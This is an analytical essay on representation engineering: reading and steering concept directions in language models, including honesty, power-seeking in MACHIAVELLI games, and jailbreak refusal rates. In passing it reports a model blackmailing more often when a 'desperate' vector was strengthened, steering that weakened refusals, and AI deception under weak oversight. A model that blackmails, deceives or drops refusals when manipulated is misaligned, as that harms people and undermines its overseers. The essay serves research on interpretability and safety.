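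The second operation works as intended only if the two groups score on opposite sides of zero. If the harmful request scored 3.5 and the harmless one 2.5, both signs would be positive and the operation would be the same as addition.

Zou and colleagues tried the first two operations on Vicuna-13B, using a reading vector for harmfulness and 500 new instructions, half of them harmful. They also tested the model under two jailbreaks, one written by hand and one found by an automated search. Each cell below gives the percentage of harmless instructions the model followed, then the percentage of harmful ones it refused.

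| | No jailbreak | Handwritten jailbreak | Automated jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 94 / 99 | 98 / 65 | 98 / 16 |
| Add | 86 / 99 | 95 / 78 | 92 / 81 |
| Add according to sign | 88 / 99 | 96 / 84 | 92 / 83 |

The improvement against the automated jailbreak was large, from 16% to over 80%. The advantage of using the sign was much smaller, at most six percentage points on any figure. Steering also reduced the share of harmless instructions the model followed, from 94% to 88% even with the sign operation.

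### Steering towards honesty

In simple demonstrations, adding the honesty reading vector made a model tell the truth about Mount Everest even when it was prompted to lie, and subtracting it made an honest model lie. For a larger test, Zou and colleagues again used the version of TruthfulQA that takes the option a model gives the highest probability as its answer. They compared their controllers with a variant of activation addition, an earlier method that adds the difference between the activations for two prompts.

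| Percentage correct | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| Activation addition (variant) | 33.7 | 38.8 |
| Reading vector | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| Contrast vector | 47.9 | 54.0 |
| LoRRA | 42.3 | 47.5 |

The contrast vector raised the larger model's score by 18.1 points, almost to the 54.2% that LAT had reached by reading the model's activations. LoRRA achieved about two-thirds of that gain with negligible extra computation. The researchers used Alpaca both to extract the reading vectors and to train LoRRA, so these controllers could not have learned the answers from TruthfulQA's questions.

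The reading vector gained only 6.5 points on the larger model and 3.1 on the smaller one. The two stronger controllers got their direction from a pair of prompts applied to each text, and LoRRA used *β* = 0, which left out the reading vector. So the large gains are evidence that altering activations can work, but they provide little evidence about the quality of the directions LAT finds.

Asking the larger model to rate truthfulness in words takes less compute and also worked well. Its ratings were more accurate than LoRRA and not far below the contrast vector, whereas the smaller model's ratings were much worse than either. Zou and colleagues report that telling a model to be truthful did not raise its standard score, even though the contrast vector comes from much the same instruction. This may be because subtracting the second prompt's activations removes what the two instructions share,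 and adding the result at ten layers has a stronger effect than the instruction alone.

A higher score means that steering made true answers more probable relative to the false ones on the list. This does not necessarily mean that the model became more honest, because a model can assign high probability to a myth without lying. Zou and colleagues nevertheless treat the improvement as further evidence that the unsteered model had been dishonest.

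### Power-seeking and immorality in games

Zou and colleagues also used LoRRA on models playing MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based adventure games in which players choose from a list of actions. Its creators labelled the actions for harms such as deception and killing, and for the power they bring. According to *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark scales its power and immorality scores so that a player who chooses at random averages 100 on each. Reward is the percentage of the available points that a player earns.

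The adapters were trained with one pair of prompts. One prompt told the model to play a "power-seeking and immoral" character, and the other told it to play a "power-aversive and moral" one. The scores are averages over 30 games.

| Model and steering | Reward | Power | Immorality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, towards power and immorality | 16.8 | 108.0 | 110.0 |
| 7 billion, no steering | 19.5 | 106.2 | 100.2 |
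| 7 billion, away from power and immorality | 19.4 | 100.0 | 93.5 |
| 13 billion, towards power and immorality | 17.6 | 105.5 | 97.6 |
| 13 billion, no steering | 17.7 | 105.4 | 96.6 |
| 13 billion, away from power and immorality | 18.8 | 99.9 | 92.4 |

Every score moved in the intended direction, but the shifts were small. Steering away from power and immorality barely reduced reward and lowered the power score by about six points in both models, to roughly the level of a random player. Steering the larger model the other way raised its power score by 0.1 and its immorality score by 1.0. Zou and colleagues give no margins of error for these averages, so differences that small could easily be noise.

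Results from Mujtaba and colleagues on ten of the same games give a sense of scale. An agent trained to collect points scored about 164 for power and 162 for ethical violations. When a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model played, adding an ethical statement to its prompt reduced violations from 103.6 to 97.0. LoRRA reduced immorality by a similar amount, 6.7 points, although the comparison is rough because the set-ups differ. The prompt lowered power by only 1.6 points, so LoRRA may have had an advantage there.

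Because the two traits shared a prompt, the experiment cannot show whether steering changed power-seeking separately from immorality. A character who stops robbing people will probably end up with less money and influence too. Steering the smaller model towards power and immorality also reduced its reward from 19.5 to 16.8, so it may have been acting out a villain more than pursuing power effectively.

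### Emotion, bias and side effects

To steer emotion, the researchers added reading vectors to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model at layers where reading worked well. The model's tone changed markedly and could become gushing, with words in capitals, or apologetic and pleading. Zou and colleagues compared some of the results to the emotional outbursts users had reported from Microsoft's Bing chatbot earlier that year. Steering the model toward positive emotion also made it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

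*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) used emotion vectors to change the output of models with between 124 million and 3 billion parameters. It cites research by Anthropic in which strengthening a "desperate" vector raised a model's rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%, while strengthening a "calm" one reduced it to zero.

Writers on complex systems warn about side effects like these weakened refusals. Zou and colleagues had raised the same warning about low-level interventions, but their own intervention, at the level of emotions, still affected a safety behaviour they had not targeted. They discovered this because they measured refusals as well as tone, and a developer who checked only whether the model sounded happier would have missed it.

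Some unplanned effects were welcome, such as when a vector extracted from statements about race also stopped the model from assuming that nurses are women. Zou and colleagues used the same approach on descriptions of patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. Steering reduced the share of descriptions that mentioned a woman from 97% to 55%, and the share that mentioned a Black woman from 60% to 13%. They took the spread from race to gender as a sign that the model has a unified representation of bias. But whether people see an untargeted effect as generalisation or as a side effect can depend on whether they like the result. To tell how specific a direction is, researchers have to measure behaviours they hope it won't change.

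The experiment on memorised text steered Llama 2 by subtracting or adding a memorisation vector. Given the beginnings of well-known quotations, the unsteered model completed 89.3% of them word for word. Subtracting a vector extracted from quotations reduced this to 47.6%, and subtracting one extracted from the openings of famous books reduced it to 37.9%. Shuffling each vector's entries kept its size but randomised its direction, and the model then still completed 85.4% and 87.4% of the quotations, so the drop depended on the direction and not just on disrupting the model. Accuracy on the dates of historical events barely changed, from 97.2% to 96.2%. Adding the vectors did not increase memorised output, though there was little room for it to rise.

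### What does a steering effect prove?

Zou and colleagues trust a reading method more if its directions also steer the model, because an intervention can show causation, while a reading shows only correlation. *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that process images, similarly holds that researchers need to prove a direction affects a model's output before concluding that the model uses it. Steering proves that changing the activations in this way changes behaviour, at least on the inputs tested. But the model may normally produce the behaviour in some other way, just as most talkative people have not been drinking, even though alcohol makes people talkative.

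Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, say that steering finds a "control handle". To claim that the model represents honesty along a direction, researchers would also have to show that the direction carries information about honesty in the model's own computation. They examined 186 claims in 50 papers on how models work internally and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported.

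A handle can work through a route that the model never uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this in real language models, and a network with three units shows how it happens. Let the input *x* be 0 or 1, let the units take the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and let the output be

*y = h₃ + 2h₂*

The output always equals *x* and comes entirely from the third unit. The first unit carries the same information but has no effect on the output. The second unit is constant, though changing it would change the output.

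The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 appears to encode *x*, because its score is 0 when *x* = 0 and 1/√2 when *x* = 1. If an experimenter runs the network with *x* = 0 but sets the score to 1/√2, the units change from (0, 0, 0) to (½, ½, 0) and the output rises to 1, as if the input had changed. The direction passes both a reading test and a steering test, but the whole effect comes through the dormant second unit.

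Many of the 2023 vectors are less vulnerable to this illusion. The difference between the network's natural activations for *x* = 1 and *x* = 0 is (1, 0, 1), which leaves out the dormant unit because that unit never varies. A direction that includes the dormant unit is more likely to appear when researchers search for whatever changes the output most. Makelov and colleagues also found that interventions on the full activations passed between layers, where representation engineers usually work, are less prone to the problem than interventions inside an MLP.

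Steering can still push activations to values they would never reach naturally. In the table of operations, addition turned (0.5, 1) into (1.5, 1). If natural activations never exceed 0.5 along the first axis, the later layers were not trained on the value they now receive. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that several common methods shift activations away from their natural range, including one that uses simple differences of means. Some shifts are harmless because they don't affect later layers, but others can activate hidden pathways. LoRRA's target of five times the contrast vector seems likely to cause such shifts, though Zou and colleagues did not test for them.

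A larger effect is not necessarily better evidence that a direction captures the concept. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, copied internal states between runs on different movie reviews in a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Copying only the part along one learned direction moved the model's judgement three times as far as copying the entire state just before the output. Since the effects of separate parts approximately add up, the rest of the state must have moved the judgement in the opposite direction by about twice the full effect. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the natural effect rather than to produce a larger one. So the contrast vector's larger gain on TruthfulQA (18.1 points, against 6.5 for the reading vector) does not show that it measures honesty more purely.

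Different directions can also have the same effect. If later layers ignore the second unit, adding (1, 0) or (1, 5) changes the output identically, although the two point in very different directions. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found many such equivalents across five traits in two models. Steering worked reliably in its experiments, but the paper concluded that behaviour alone cannot show which direction carries a concept. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026), a probe on a larger model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, showed the same gap between reading and steering as logistic regression did for utility. It separated two kinds of reasoning step almost perfectly, but its direction was not the most effective for steering.

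Removing a direction tests something closer to normal use. Llama 2 stayed accurate on utility after the Love–Hate direction was removed, so it evidently did not depend on that direction alone, although self-repair could also hide a real dependence. Joshi and colleagues recommend further checks, such as whether a direction works on new kinds of input, leaves unrelated behaviour alone, and combines properly with the model's other computations. The memorisation vectors passed versions of the first two checks, since a vector from book openings worked on quotations and left the recall of dates almost intact. The 2023 paper provides less evidence of this kind for most of the other vectors.

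A developer who only wants more truthful answers can use a steering direction without knowing whether it matches the model's own representation of honesty, but there is still a risk that it will fail on new inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering is less reliable when the differences between contrast pairs do not point in the same direction. An investigator who wants to say that a model lied needs stronger evidence, because a direction that can make a model lie may not be involved in the lies it tells unprompted.

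## Do the methods follow from complex-systems premises?

The argument from complexity is that researchers should study a neural network at the level where general rules hold. Only its fourth premise identifies that level with representations. Zou and colleagues made six main design choices. For each, one can ask whether someone could accept the first three premises but reject the choice without contradiction and, if so, whether those premises still make the choice more natural than the alternatives.

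None of the six methods follows strictly from complex-systems premises. The premises favour two, have no clear bearing on one, and give some reason to distrust the other three.

| Design choice | Bearing of the premises | What the choice also assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Record a whole layer's activations | Favour it | A concept is readable at one layer and one token |
| Compare contrast pairs | Some reason for doubt | Changing the concept leaves everything else as it was |
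| Look for one straight direction | Some reason for doubt | The concept varies along a line |
| Use principal components | No clear bearing | The concept causes the largest differences within pairs |
| Steer by adding a vector | Some reason for doubt | Later layers treat the altered activations like natural ones |
| Test by intervening | Favour it | The intervention changes little besides its target |

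### The choices one by one

Of the methods, recording whole layers seems to follow most closely from complex-systems premises. If a network spreads its functions over many units, as Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside stressed in 2022, a researcher who records the units one at a time will probably miss a concept. But this premise doesn't determine which units to group. LAT finds a separate vector for each layer, whereas a student of complex systems might have started with the interactions between layers. Even the lie detector, which uses 20 layers, only adds up their scores.

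Zou and colleagues mostly give practical reasons for their choices. They record activity at the last token because the model is about to answer. They favour unlabelled examples partly because human labels can be biased, which would matter for any concept that a model represents better than people do. They pair similar examples because pairing worked better in their experiments. These reasons would all hold equally well even if networks were not complex systems.

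A contrast pair isolates its concept only if the concept doesn't interact with whatever else is in the text. Suppose a layer's activation depends on honesty *h*, which is 0 or 1, and on a topic *t*, which is 1 or −1:

*a = h u + t w + h t z*

Here *u*, *w* and *z* are patterns across the units. Changing *h* from 0 to 1 changes the activation by *u + t z*. The topic pattern *w* cancels, as intended, but the interaction *z* remains. With *u* = (2, 0) and *z* = (0, 3), the difference is (2, 3) for one topic and (2, −3) for the other. This is the kind of spread that makes PCA return the wrong direction. Averaging the differences recovers (2, 0) if the topics are balanced, but gives (2, 1.5) if three-quarters of the pairs have *t* = 1.

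Neuroscientists who subtract one brain scan from another call the assumption of no interaction "pure insertion", and some have criticised it for decades. Anyone who thinks interactions make a system complex has a particular reason to worry about it.

Principal components have a looser connection to the premises. Neuroscientists often use PCA to plot the activity of a population of neurons, so someone with Hopfieldian sympathies would naturally use it. But Hendrycks and Woodside also wrote that complex systems are too interdependent for much of statistics, and that studying parts two at a time does not capture the whole. PCA is a statistical method that uses only averages and the correlations between pairs of units. The best reason to use it is that it often works. On scenarios of high and low utility, the first component accounted for far more of the variation than any of the next nine. However,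 the researchers had picked scenarios that differed in utility, which would tend to make utility a large source of variation.

Steering by adding the same vector for every input doesn't account for how the vector will interact with the model's existing activations. The contrast vector partly addresses this. Recomputing it at each layer is the step that most resembles complex-systems thinking, though anyone who tried to edit ten layers at once could have run into the same difficulty. Leveson's approach to safety would suggest going further and using feedback, so that a controller keeps checking its effect and adjusting. The researchers used a simple version of this in a few examples, where they steered a model towards honesty after detecting a high level of dishonesty, but most of their steering used a strength fixed in advance.

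Testing by intervention fits the premises well, because if nobody can predict a system's behaviour from its parts, researchers have to change something and watch what happens. But experimenters in every field do this, including circuit researchers. The recovery test is modelled on work in genetics, a field that accepts explanations by parts. The more distinctive advice from complex-systems theory is to look for diffuse, unplanned effects. None of the paper's four kinds of test is designed to find them, although some experiments did measure side effects.

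### Subspaces and the Hopfieldian standard

The methods meet only part of the Hopfieldian standard, so the neuroscience does not fully supply what the general theory of complex systems lacks. Zou and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that they "mainly analyzed subspaces of representations" and leave trajectories to future work.

A subspace is a flat slice through the larger space, and a single reading vector defines a one-dimensional subspace, a line. Scores along this line can help establish two things a Hopfieldian account needs, a space of population activity and representations with content. Steering shows that changes along the line affect behaviour, and a vector's success on unfamiliar scenarios is some evidence that it has content beyond the original examples. The scores don't show how the model gets from one state to the next, which Hopfieldians call computation.

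Suppose a model writes four tokens with honesty scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2, and then another four with scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2. Both sets add up to zero, but the model moves towards honesty in the first and away from it in the second. The lie detector would show the order because it scores every token. But LAT pools the activations from all the tokens of a response to find a single vector per layer, and it has no rule for predicting a score from the earlier ones. A Hopfieldian would want that rule, or at least a map of where paths through activation space tend to go.

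The paper does include one picture of trajectories. Zou and colleagues plotted the first two principal components token by token as a model read scenarios of high and low utility, and the paths for the two kinds of scenario separated. They describe the plot as an illustration, and it doesn't show how the model decides which scenario is better.

LAT also keeps one dimension per concept and discards the rest, whereas Barack and Krakauer explained the monkeys' mistakes in the memory task by a loss of dimensions. One dimension may be enough for monitoring honesty, but a Hopfieldian would look for an explanation of the model's errors in the discarded dimensions.

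### Can linear methods suit a nonlinear system?

Hendrycks and Hiscott count nonlinear connections among the features that make AI models complex. The methods, however, are linear at almost every step. A reading is a weighted sum, and steering adds a vector in the hope that its effect will be predictable. If *E(v)* is the change in some behaviour when researchers add *v*, fully linear steering would satisfy

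*E(c v) = c E(v)*

*E(v + w) = E(v) + E(w)*

for any strength *c* and any two directions *v* and *w*. Networks need not obey either equation. A unit that computes max(0, *x* − 1), starting from *x* = 0, does nothing when someone adds 1 to its input and outputs 1 when someone adds 2.

A defender can reply that coarse variables often follow simple laws even when the underlying details are complicated. Mixing equal amounts of water at 20°C and 60°C gives water very close to 40°C, despite the collisions between molecules. Honesty, on this view, could be like temperature and follow a simple additive rule at its own level. Gell-Mann thought scientists should look for general rules of this sort.

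Temperature, however, is a poor model for a direction in activation space. It is reliable because it averages over a vast number of nearly independent molecules. Random fluctuations in a sum of *N* independent parts shrink relative to the total roughly as 1/√*N*, so for 10²² molecules they are about one part in 100 billion. For the 5,120 units in a layer they would be about 1.4%, even if the units were independent, and training makes them depend on one another. Which unit has which activation also matters a great deal, whereas temperature does not depend on which molecule has which speed. When Zou and colleagues shuffled the entries of their memorisation vectors, most of the effect disappeared.

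A better comparison is a vibrating string. A note is a particular pattern of movement along the whole string, and rearranging the pieces would destroy it. Small vibrations add together almost perfectly, while large ones interfere. The same should be true of steering for a basic mathematical reason: nearly any smooth function looks like a straight line if one zooms in far enough. If *f* is the later part of a network, then for small *c*

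*f(a + c v) ≈ f(a) + c × (the slope of f at a in the direction v)*

So gentle steering should have roughly linear effects in almost any network, complex or not. The cases where stronger steering works are the ones that need explaining.

Nonlinear processing can also produce results that a linear method can read, as neurons with mixed selectivity do. A language model could likewise do complicated processing in its early layers and represent the result along a line in a later one. This is the best way to reconcile linear probes with the complex-systems premises, but it is an additional hypothesis about what training produces. The premises are equally compatible with concepts represented along a curve, like the days of the week.

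The 2023 results show some signs of nonlinearity. When Zou and colleagues tried 500 harmful instructions on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, it complied with none of them normally, none when they added sadness and all of them when they added happiness. This looks like a threshold, although counting refusals could make a smooth internal change look abrupt. Subtracting the memorisation vector greatly reduced word-for-word quotation, but adding the vector also reduced quotation slightly, from 89.3% of completions to 81.6%. In descriptions of sarcoidosis patients, strengthening the bias correction reduced mentions of women until they levelled off at about half, whereas a linear effect would have kept reducing them.

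Researchers could test this directly by varying the strength in small steps and plotting the log-odds of the behaviour, which, unlike percentages, have no floor or ceiling. They could also add two vectors, compare the combined effect with the sum of their separate effects, and repeat the comparison on different topics.

The temperature analogy suggests a more demanding test. Physicists can predict how a cup of tea will cool from its temperature and a few other bulk quantities, without knowing where the molecules are. To test whether honesty works like this, researchers could collect many texts with the same honesty score at layer 15 but otherwise very different activations, and see whether their scores still agree at layer 20. If a few other high-level scores could account for any disagreement, there would be a law at the level of concepts. If the scores scattered unpredictably, researchers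 could still use the direction to measure honesty, but the level of representations would lack the general rules that were supposed to justify studying it. Applied mathematicians use much the same check in other fields, preparing many detailed states that share a coarse value and running a short simulation from each.

### Rebuilding risk from utility and probability

One experiment in the 2023 paper did look for a rule relating high-level concepts. It compared direct readings of risk with expected losses calculated from separate readings of probability and utility.

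The calculation needed a step that matters for interpreting the result. A LAT score for probability is not itself a probability, so the team converted the scores *s* of an action's five possible consequences with the formula that language models use to choose words:

*pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s₅))*

A shorter example has three consequences, with probability scores of 2, 1 and 0 and utilities of 1, −1 and −4. The formula turns the scores into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the two bad outcomes count, so the risk is 0.24 × 1 + 0.09 × 4, or about 0.60.

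The calculated risk depends on where zero lies on the utility scale, and a LAT score has no natural zero. If every utility in the example were one point higher, the risk would fall to 0.27. The result therefore shows that two measures tend to rise and fall together, which is much weaker than showing that the model computes risk with this formula.

The two measures agreed best in the early layers. If the model computed risk from probability and utility, one might expect the measures to agree best where those concepts are easiest to read, but in the paper's tests utility was most readable in the middle and later layers. This strengthens the suspicion that alarming words raised both measures.

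Breaking risk down into probability and utility is decomposition. Hendrycks and Woodside wrote in 2022 that the interconnections in complex systems make decomposition less effective. Yet in the appendix to the 2023 paper, Zou and colleagues list decomposition as a feature of the top-down approach and composition as a feature of the bottom-up one. AI2050, a philanthropic programme that funds the work, also describes representation engineering as breaking AI systems down into subsystems that are easier to control, in its *Community Perspective* profile of Hendrycks.

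The contradiction is only partial, because the 2022 warning was mainly about dividing a system into components and studying them in isolation, whereas top-down researchers divide a problem into subproblems and then look for the subsystem that handles each one. Complexity theorists have also written favorably about decomposition. Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, argued in 1962 that many complex systems are "nearly decomposable", because their parts interact much more strongly within subsystems than between them.

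Still, concepts can interact as much as components do. Suppose a model rates outcomes as more likely when they are pleasant. Its readings of probability and utility would then be entangled, so researchers could not study one without the other. They could check for this by steering the utility of one outcome and measuring the probability and risk readings. If the model computes risk from the two concepts separately, its risk reading should change by about as much as the formula predicts, and its probability reading should not change. The 2023 experiment only compared readings, so it cannot show whether the two concepts are separate or entangled.

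Success in that test would be awkward for the complex-systems premises in one respect. Their defenders emphasise properties of the whole that people cannot find in the parts, yet a researcher would have recovered a whole from two parts with a one-line formula. The defenders could fairly answer that they had chosen the right parts, but that would be an argument for decomposing a system well, which circuit researchers would accept too.

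### What else people concluded from the same premises

If the premises led naturally to representations, other people who held them should have ended up there too. A good test case is Jacob Steinhardt, who supervised Hendrycks's doctoral research and credits him as an early proponent of the complex-systems view. Steinhardt's *Complex Systems Are Hard to Control* (2023) describes deep neural networks as complex adaptive systems, whose components respond to their environment and to one another, and draws six lessons for safety:

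1. Avoid giving a system a smooth path towards bad behaviour. If developers start with poor oversight and improve it slowly, a model may learn to deceive step by step, much as bacteria evolve resistance when patients take low doses of antibiotics.
2. Consider not building some systems at all.
3. Use a variety of models, so that they can act as checks on one another.
4. Avoid runaway feedback loops, such as a system that keeps improving itself.
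5. Make a system safe while it is small and keep it safe as it grows.
6. Train models to have limited aims, for example by teaching them to stop pursuing a goal after a certain point.

None of these involves reading or editing a model's internal activity. Steinhardt comes closest when he suggests that groups of neurons spread through a network might develop goals of their own, as a compulsion can in a human brain. That could be a reason to look inside the network, but he doesn't recommend a way to do it.

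The fifth lesson counts somewhat against representation engineering. Steinhardt argues that developers should not expect fine-tuning to fix a model that is misaligned after its initial training. LoRRA is a brief form of fine-tuning, and the other controllers also act on a finished model. Steinhardt adds that emergent goals in complex systems "cannot be easily directed through either top-down or bottom-up intervention". By top-down he means something like a company's official principles, so the remark isn't directly about activations. But his explanation, that such systems contain redundant parts and tend to resist change, would apply to steering as well. GPT-4 helped write the list of lessons, so the list may draw partly on ideas that were already common.

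Hendrycks had drawn different recommendations from the premises in 2022. Besides diversifying research, he and Woodside recommended improving the safety culture of AI research and winning over leading researchers. They claimed that complex-systems theory also offers insights into neural networks, but did not propose studying representations.

Hendrycks's later textbook, The AI Safety Book, has a similar emphasis. The conclusion to its chapter on complex systems describes AI safety as a "wicked problem" that will probably require continuing, coordinated effort, unlike a mathematical puzzle that someone can solve once. This sensible advice is compatible with almost any technique.

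### The best case for the premises

The premises were more useful for deciding what to look for, and when to stop looking, than for deciding how to search. If many interacting units can produce orderly behaviour that nobody designed, a network trained only to predict text might contain an organised representation of honesty or power. It makes sense to look for that representation directly, without first explaining the units. It also makes sense to try the same method on many concepts, since general rules at the level of representations should apply to more than one concept. Someone who expected every skill to have its own circuit would have had less reason to think that one procedure could work for emotions, social bias and memorised quotations. To this extent the premises led to a prediction that could have failed, and the breadth of the 2023 results is evidence for it.

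The complex-systems premises also affect what counts as a finished result. Suppose a researcher finds a direction in a model's activations that tracks honesty in new situations and makes the model more honest when added. Someone who thinks that only mechanisms explain behaviour will regard this as a clue and look for the components that produced the direction. Someone who accepts the premises can treat it as a finding in its own right, as chemists did with the bonds they inferred before physicists could derive them.

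However, the standard is loose. Curved surfaces, trajectories, groups of layers and patterns in a model's answers could all meet it if they followed rules of their own. To justify choosing a straight line between two prompts, a researcher also needs the assumptions in the right-hand column of the table, which concern the geometry of activations and the design of experiments.

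## Would the methods have arisen without the complex-systems framing?

The core of representation engineering would almost certainly have appeared without complex-systems ideas, because most of it already had. By August 2023, other researchers had found directions for concepts by comparing paired inputs, extracted them with principal components, and steered language models by adding vectors to their activations. None of them gave complexity theory or neuroscience as a reason. Zou and colleagues added several things in October 2023, and it is less certain that those would have appeared without complex-systems ideas.

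### Word vectors, smiles and stripes

The arithmetic began with single words. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, studied a network that had learned to predict the next word in broadcast news. It kept one list of numbers, or vector, for each word. Pairs of words with the same relationship turned out to differ by roughly the same amount, so that

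*king − man + woman ≈ queen*

The same method worked for grammar, since the vectors for "apple" and "apples" differed in much the same way as those for "car" and "cars". The best vectors gave the right word for 39.6% of 8,000 such questions, while guessing would have been right far less than 1% of the time. Mikolov and his co-authors were looking for regularities in what the network had learned, but these surprised them because it had not been explicitly taught grammar or meanings.

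Three years later, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, used this arithmetic to find and remove stereotypes. They took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and centred each pair on its midpoint, which preserves what the pairs have in common much as LAT's alternating signs do. The first principal component of the ten pairs accounted for most of the variation, and they took it as the direction for gender. They then projected it out of words that should be neutral, such as "nurse", but left it in words such as "queen". They worried that a search engine using such vectors might rank John's web page above Mary's when someone looked for a computer science student.

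Two of the 2023 techniques, principal components of paired differences and removal by projection, therefore existed in 2016. But a word in these systems has the same vector in every sentence, whereas a language model's activations depend on context. Researchers could not use a word's fixed vector to tell whether a model was lying in a particular statement.

By 2016, researchers could make a generated face smile by shifting an image generator's internal numbers along a single direction. Zou and colleagues cite work going back to 2015 that used directions to change a generator's output.

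Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, came closer to a top-down method. Someone who wants to know whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras collects some pictures of striped things, perhaps only 30. A linear classifier learns to separate the network's activations on these pictures from its activations on random ones, and the direction at right angles to the boundary becomes the "concept activation vector". The next step is to calculate how fast the network's score for "zebra" would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction:

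*sensitivity = (gradient of the zebra score) · v*

This is the slope that makes gentle steering roughly linear. The final result is the share of zebra pictures for which the slope is positive. Even a meaningless set of pictures yields some direction, so Kim and colleagues typically repeated the training 500 times with different random pictures and discarded concepts with inconsistent results.

This method already starts from a human concept, looks for it across a whole layer and tests its influence on the output. Its inventors wanted people with little expertise in machine learning to be able to examine a network using their own concepts. They mention the "complexity" of deep learning models only in the everyday sense, as one reason the models are hard to interpret.

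### Steering vectors and hidden knowledge

Steering language models grew out of research on controlled text generation, which studies methods for making a model write in a chosen style or mood. The Plug-and-Play Language Model, an early system from 2019, used a separate classifier for each attribute and repeatedly adjusted the language model's activations toward the classifier's target. This was slow because each adjustment required a forward and backward pass through the model.

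In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) looked for a single vector that would make the smallest version of GPT-2 write a given sentence. They added a random vector to the model's activations and adjusted it by gradient descent to make the sentence as probable as possible. Vectors added in the middle layers reproduced almost any sentence nearly perfectly. They called these vectors steering vectors.

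Subramani and colleagues could also do arithmetic with steering vectors. They averaged the vectors of 100 positive restaurant reviews, subtracted the average for 100 negative ones, and added the difference to the vector of a new sentence. At one and a half times normal strength, "the desserts were very bland" became "the desserts were very tasty". They wanted to control a model without retraining it, and their explanation of why this might work was simply that the model already contained the necessary information.

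The nearest forerunner of the 2023 reading method was *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, December 2022). It starts from the problem that training can teach a model to write falsehoods. A model trained to imitate people reproduces their mistakes, and one trained on human ratings may make errors the raters miss. Burns and colleagues wanted to recover knowledge from a model's activations without labels showing which answers were right.

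Their main method, Contrast-Consistent Search, takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and runs the model on it twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". A probe gives each version a probability of being true, *p⁺* and *p⁻*, and training minimises

*loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²*

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term discourages the probe from assigning both a probability near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

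Burns and colleagues also tried something simpler, which was to subtract the activations for "No" from those for "Yes" and take the first principal component. Suppose one unit responds to the word "Yes" and another to whether the statement is true. The differences might then be

(3, 2), (3, −2), (3, 2), (3, −2)

Centring subtracts the average, (3, 0), and leaves only the second unit, which tracks truth. The same step would have erased the signal in the honesty experiments, but it was useful here because the pairs all shared only their wording, which Burns's team wanted to remove.

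Averaged over five models, the principal component was right 70.1% of the time and Contrast-Consistent Search 71.2%. Zou and colleagues later compared LAT with Contrast-Consistent Search on six sets of questions, using the DeBERTa model, and reported an average of 82% for LAT against 69%. Principal components are unlikely to explain much of that gain, since they did slightly worse than Contrast-Consistent Search on DeBERTa in the 2022 tests. The differences in prompts and in which token the researchers read are more likely explanations.

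The 2022 paper also anticipated the interest in lying. It described a hypothetical AI trained to play Diplomacy, a board game that rewards deceit. Such an AI might mislead its opponents while representing the truth internally. The paper included no test of this kind, but suggested lie detection as a good one for later researchers.

### The months before October 2023

In May 2023, Alex Turner and four collaborators explained in a blog post how to steer GPT-2-XL, a larger GPT-2 model, by adding an activation vector. They had already done something similar with a maze-solving network, where one vector made it head for the top right corner. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) followed with a paper in August, which they later revised as *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*.

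Their method, activation addition, needs only two prompts. The researcher pads "Love" and "Hate" to the same length, records the activations of both at one layer, subtracts the second set from the first, multiplies the difference by a strength, and adds the result to the activations of a new prompt. Given "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, while the steered one wrote "you are so beautiful". At the best layer, a vector for weddings raised the share of texts that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%. Zou and colleagues used a variant of this method as a comparison for steering towards honesty, and took the same two words, "Love" and "Hate", for one of their utility directions.

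Turner and colleagues, who invented the closest steering method, thought that models have abilities that prompts fail to bring out. For instance, a model might have learned to write like a poet and to reason like a mathematician, yet no prompt would make it do both, because hardly anyone in its training data did. They hoped that steering could activate "the circuitry for eloquent speech" and the circuitry for mathematics at the same time. It would be odd for them to describe the method in terms of circuits if it depended on rejecting circuits.

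In June 2023, Li, Patel and colleagues published another steering method in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They had noticed that a probe on the activations of LLaMA, Meta's predecessor to Llama 2, could identify true answers on TruthfulQA about 40 percentage points more accurately than the model produced them. They trained a separate probe on each attention head, one of the parallel parts of a layer's attention. The best probe was 83.3% accurate, and many were no better than chance.

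They then shifted only the most accurate heads. If *h* is such a head's output, the altered output is

*h′ = h + α σ θ*

where *θ* is the truthful direction, *σ* is how much the head's activations normally vary along it, and *α* sets the strength. For *θ* they compared the probe's own weights with the difference between the average true and false activations, and adopted the latter. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, this raised truthfulness from 32.5% to 65.1%. Li and colleagues also worried that training a model to please its raters might reward deception. They make no claim to understand what the change does inside the model.

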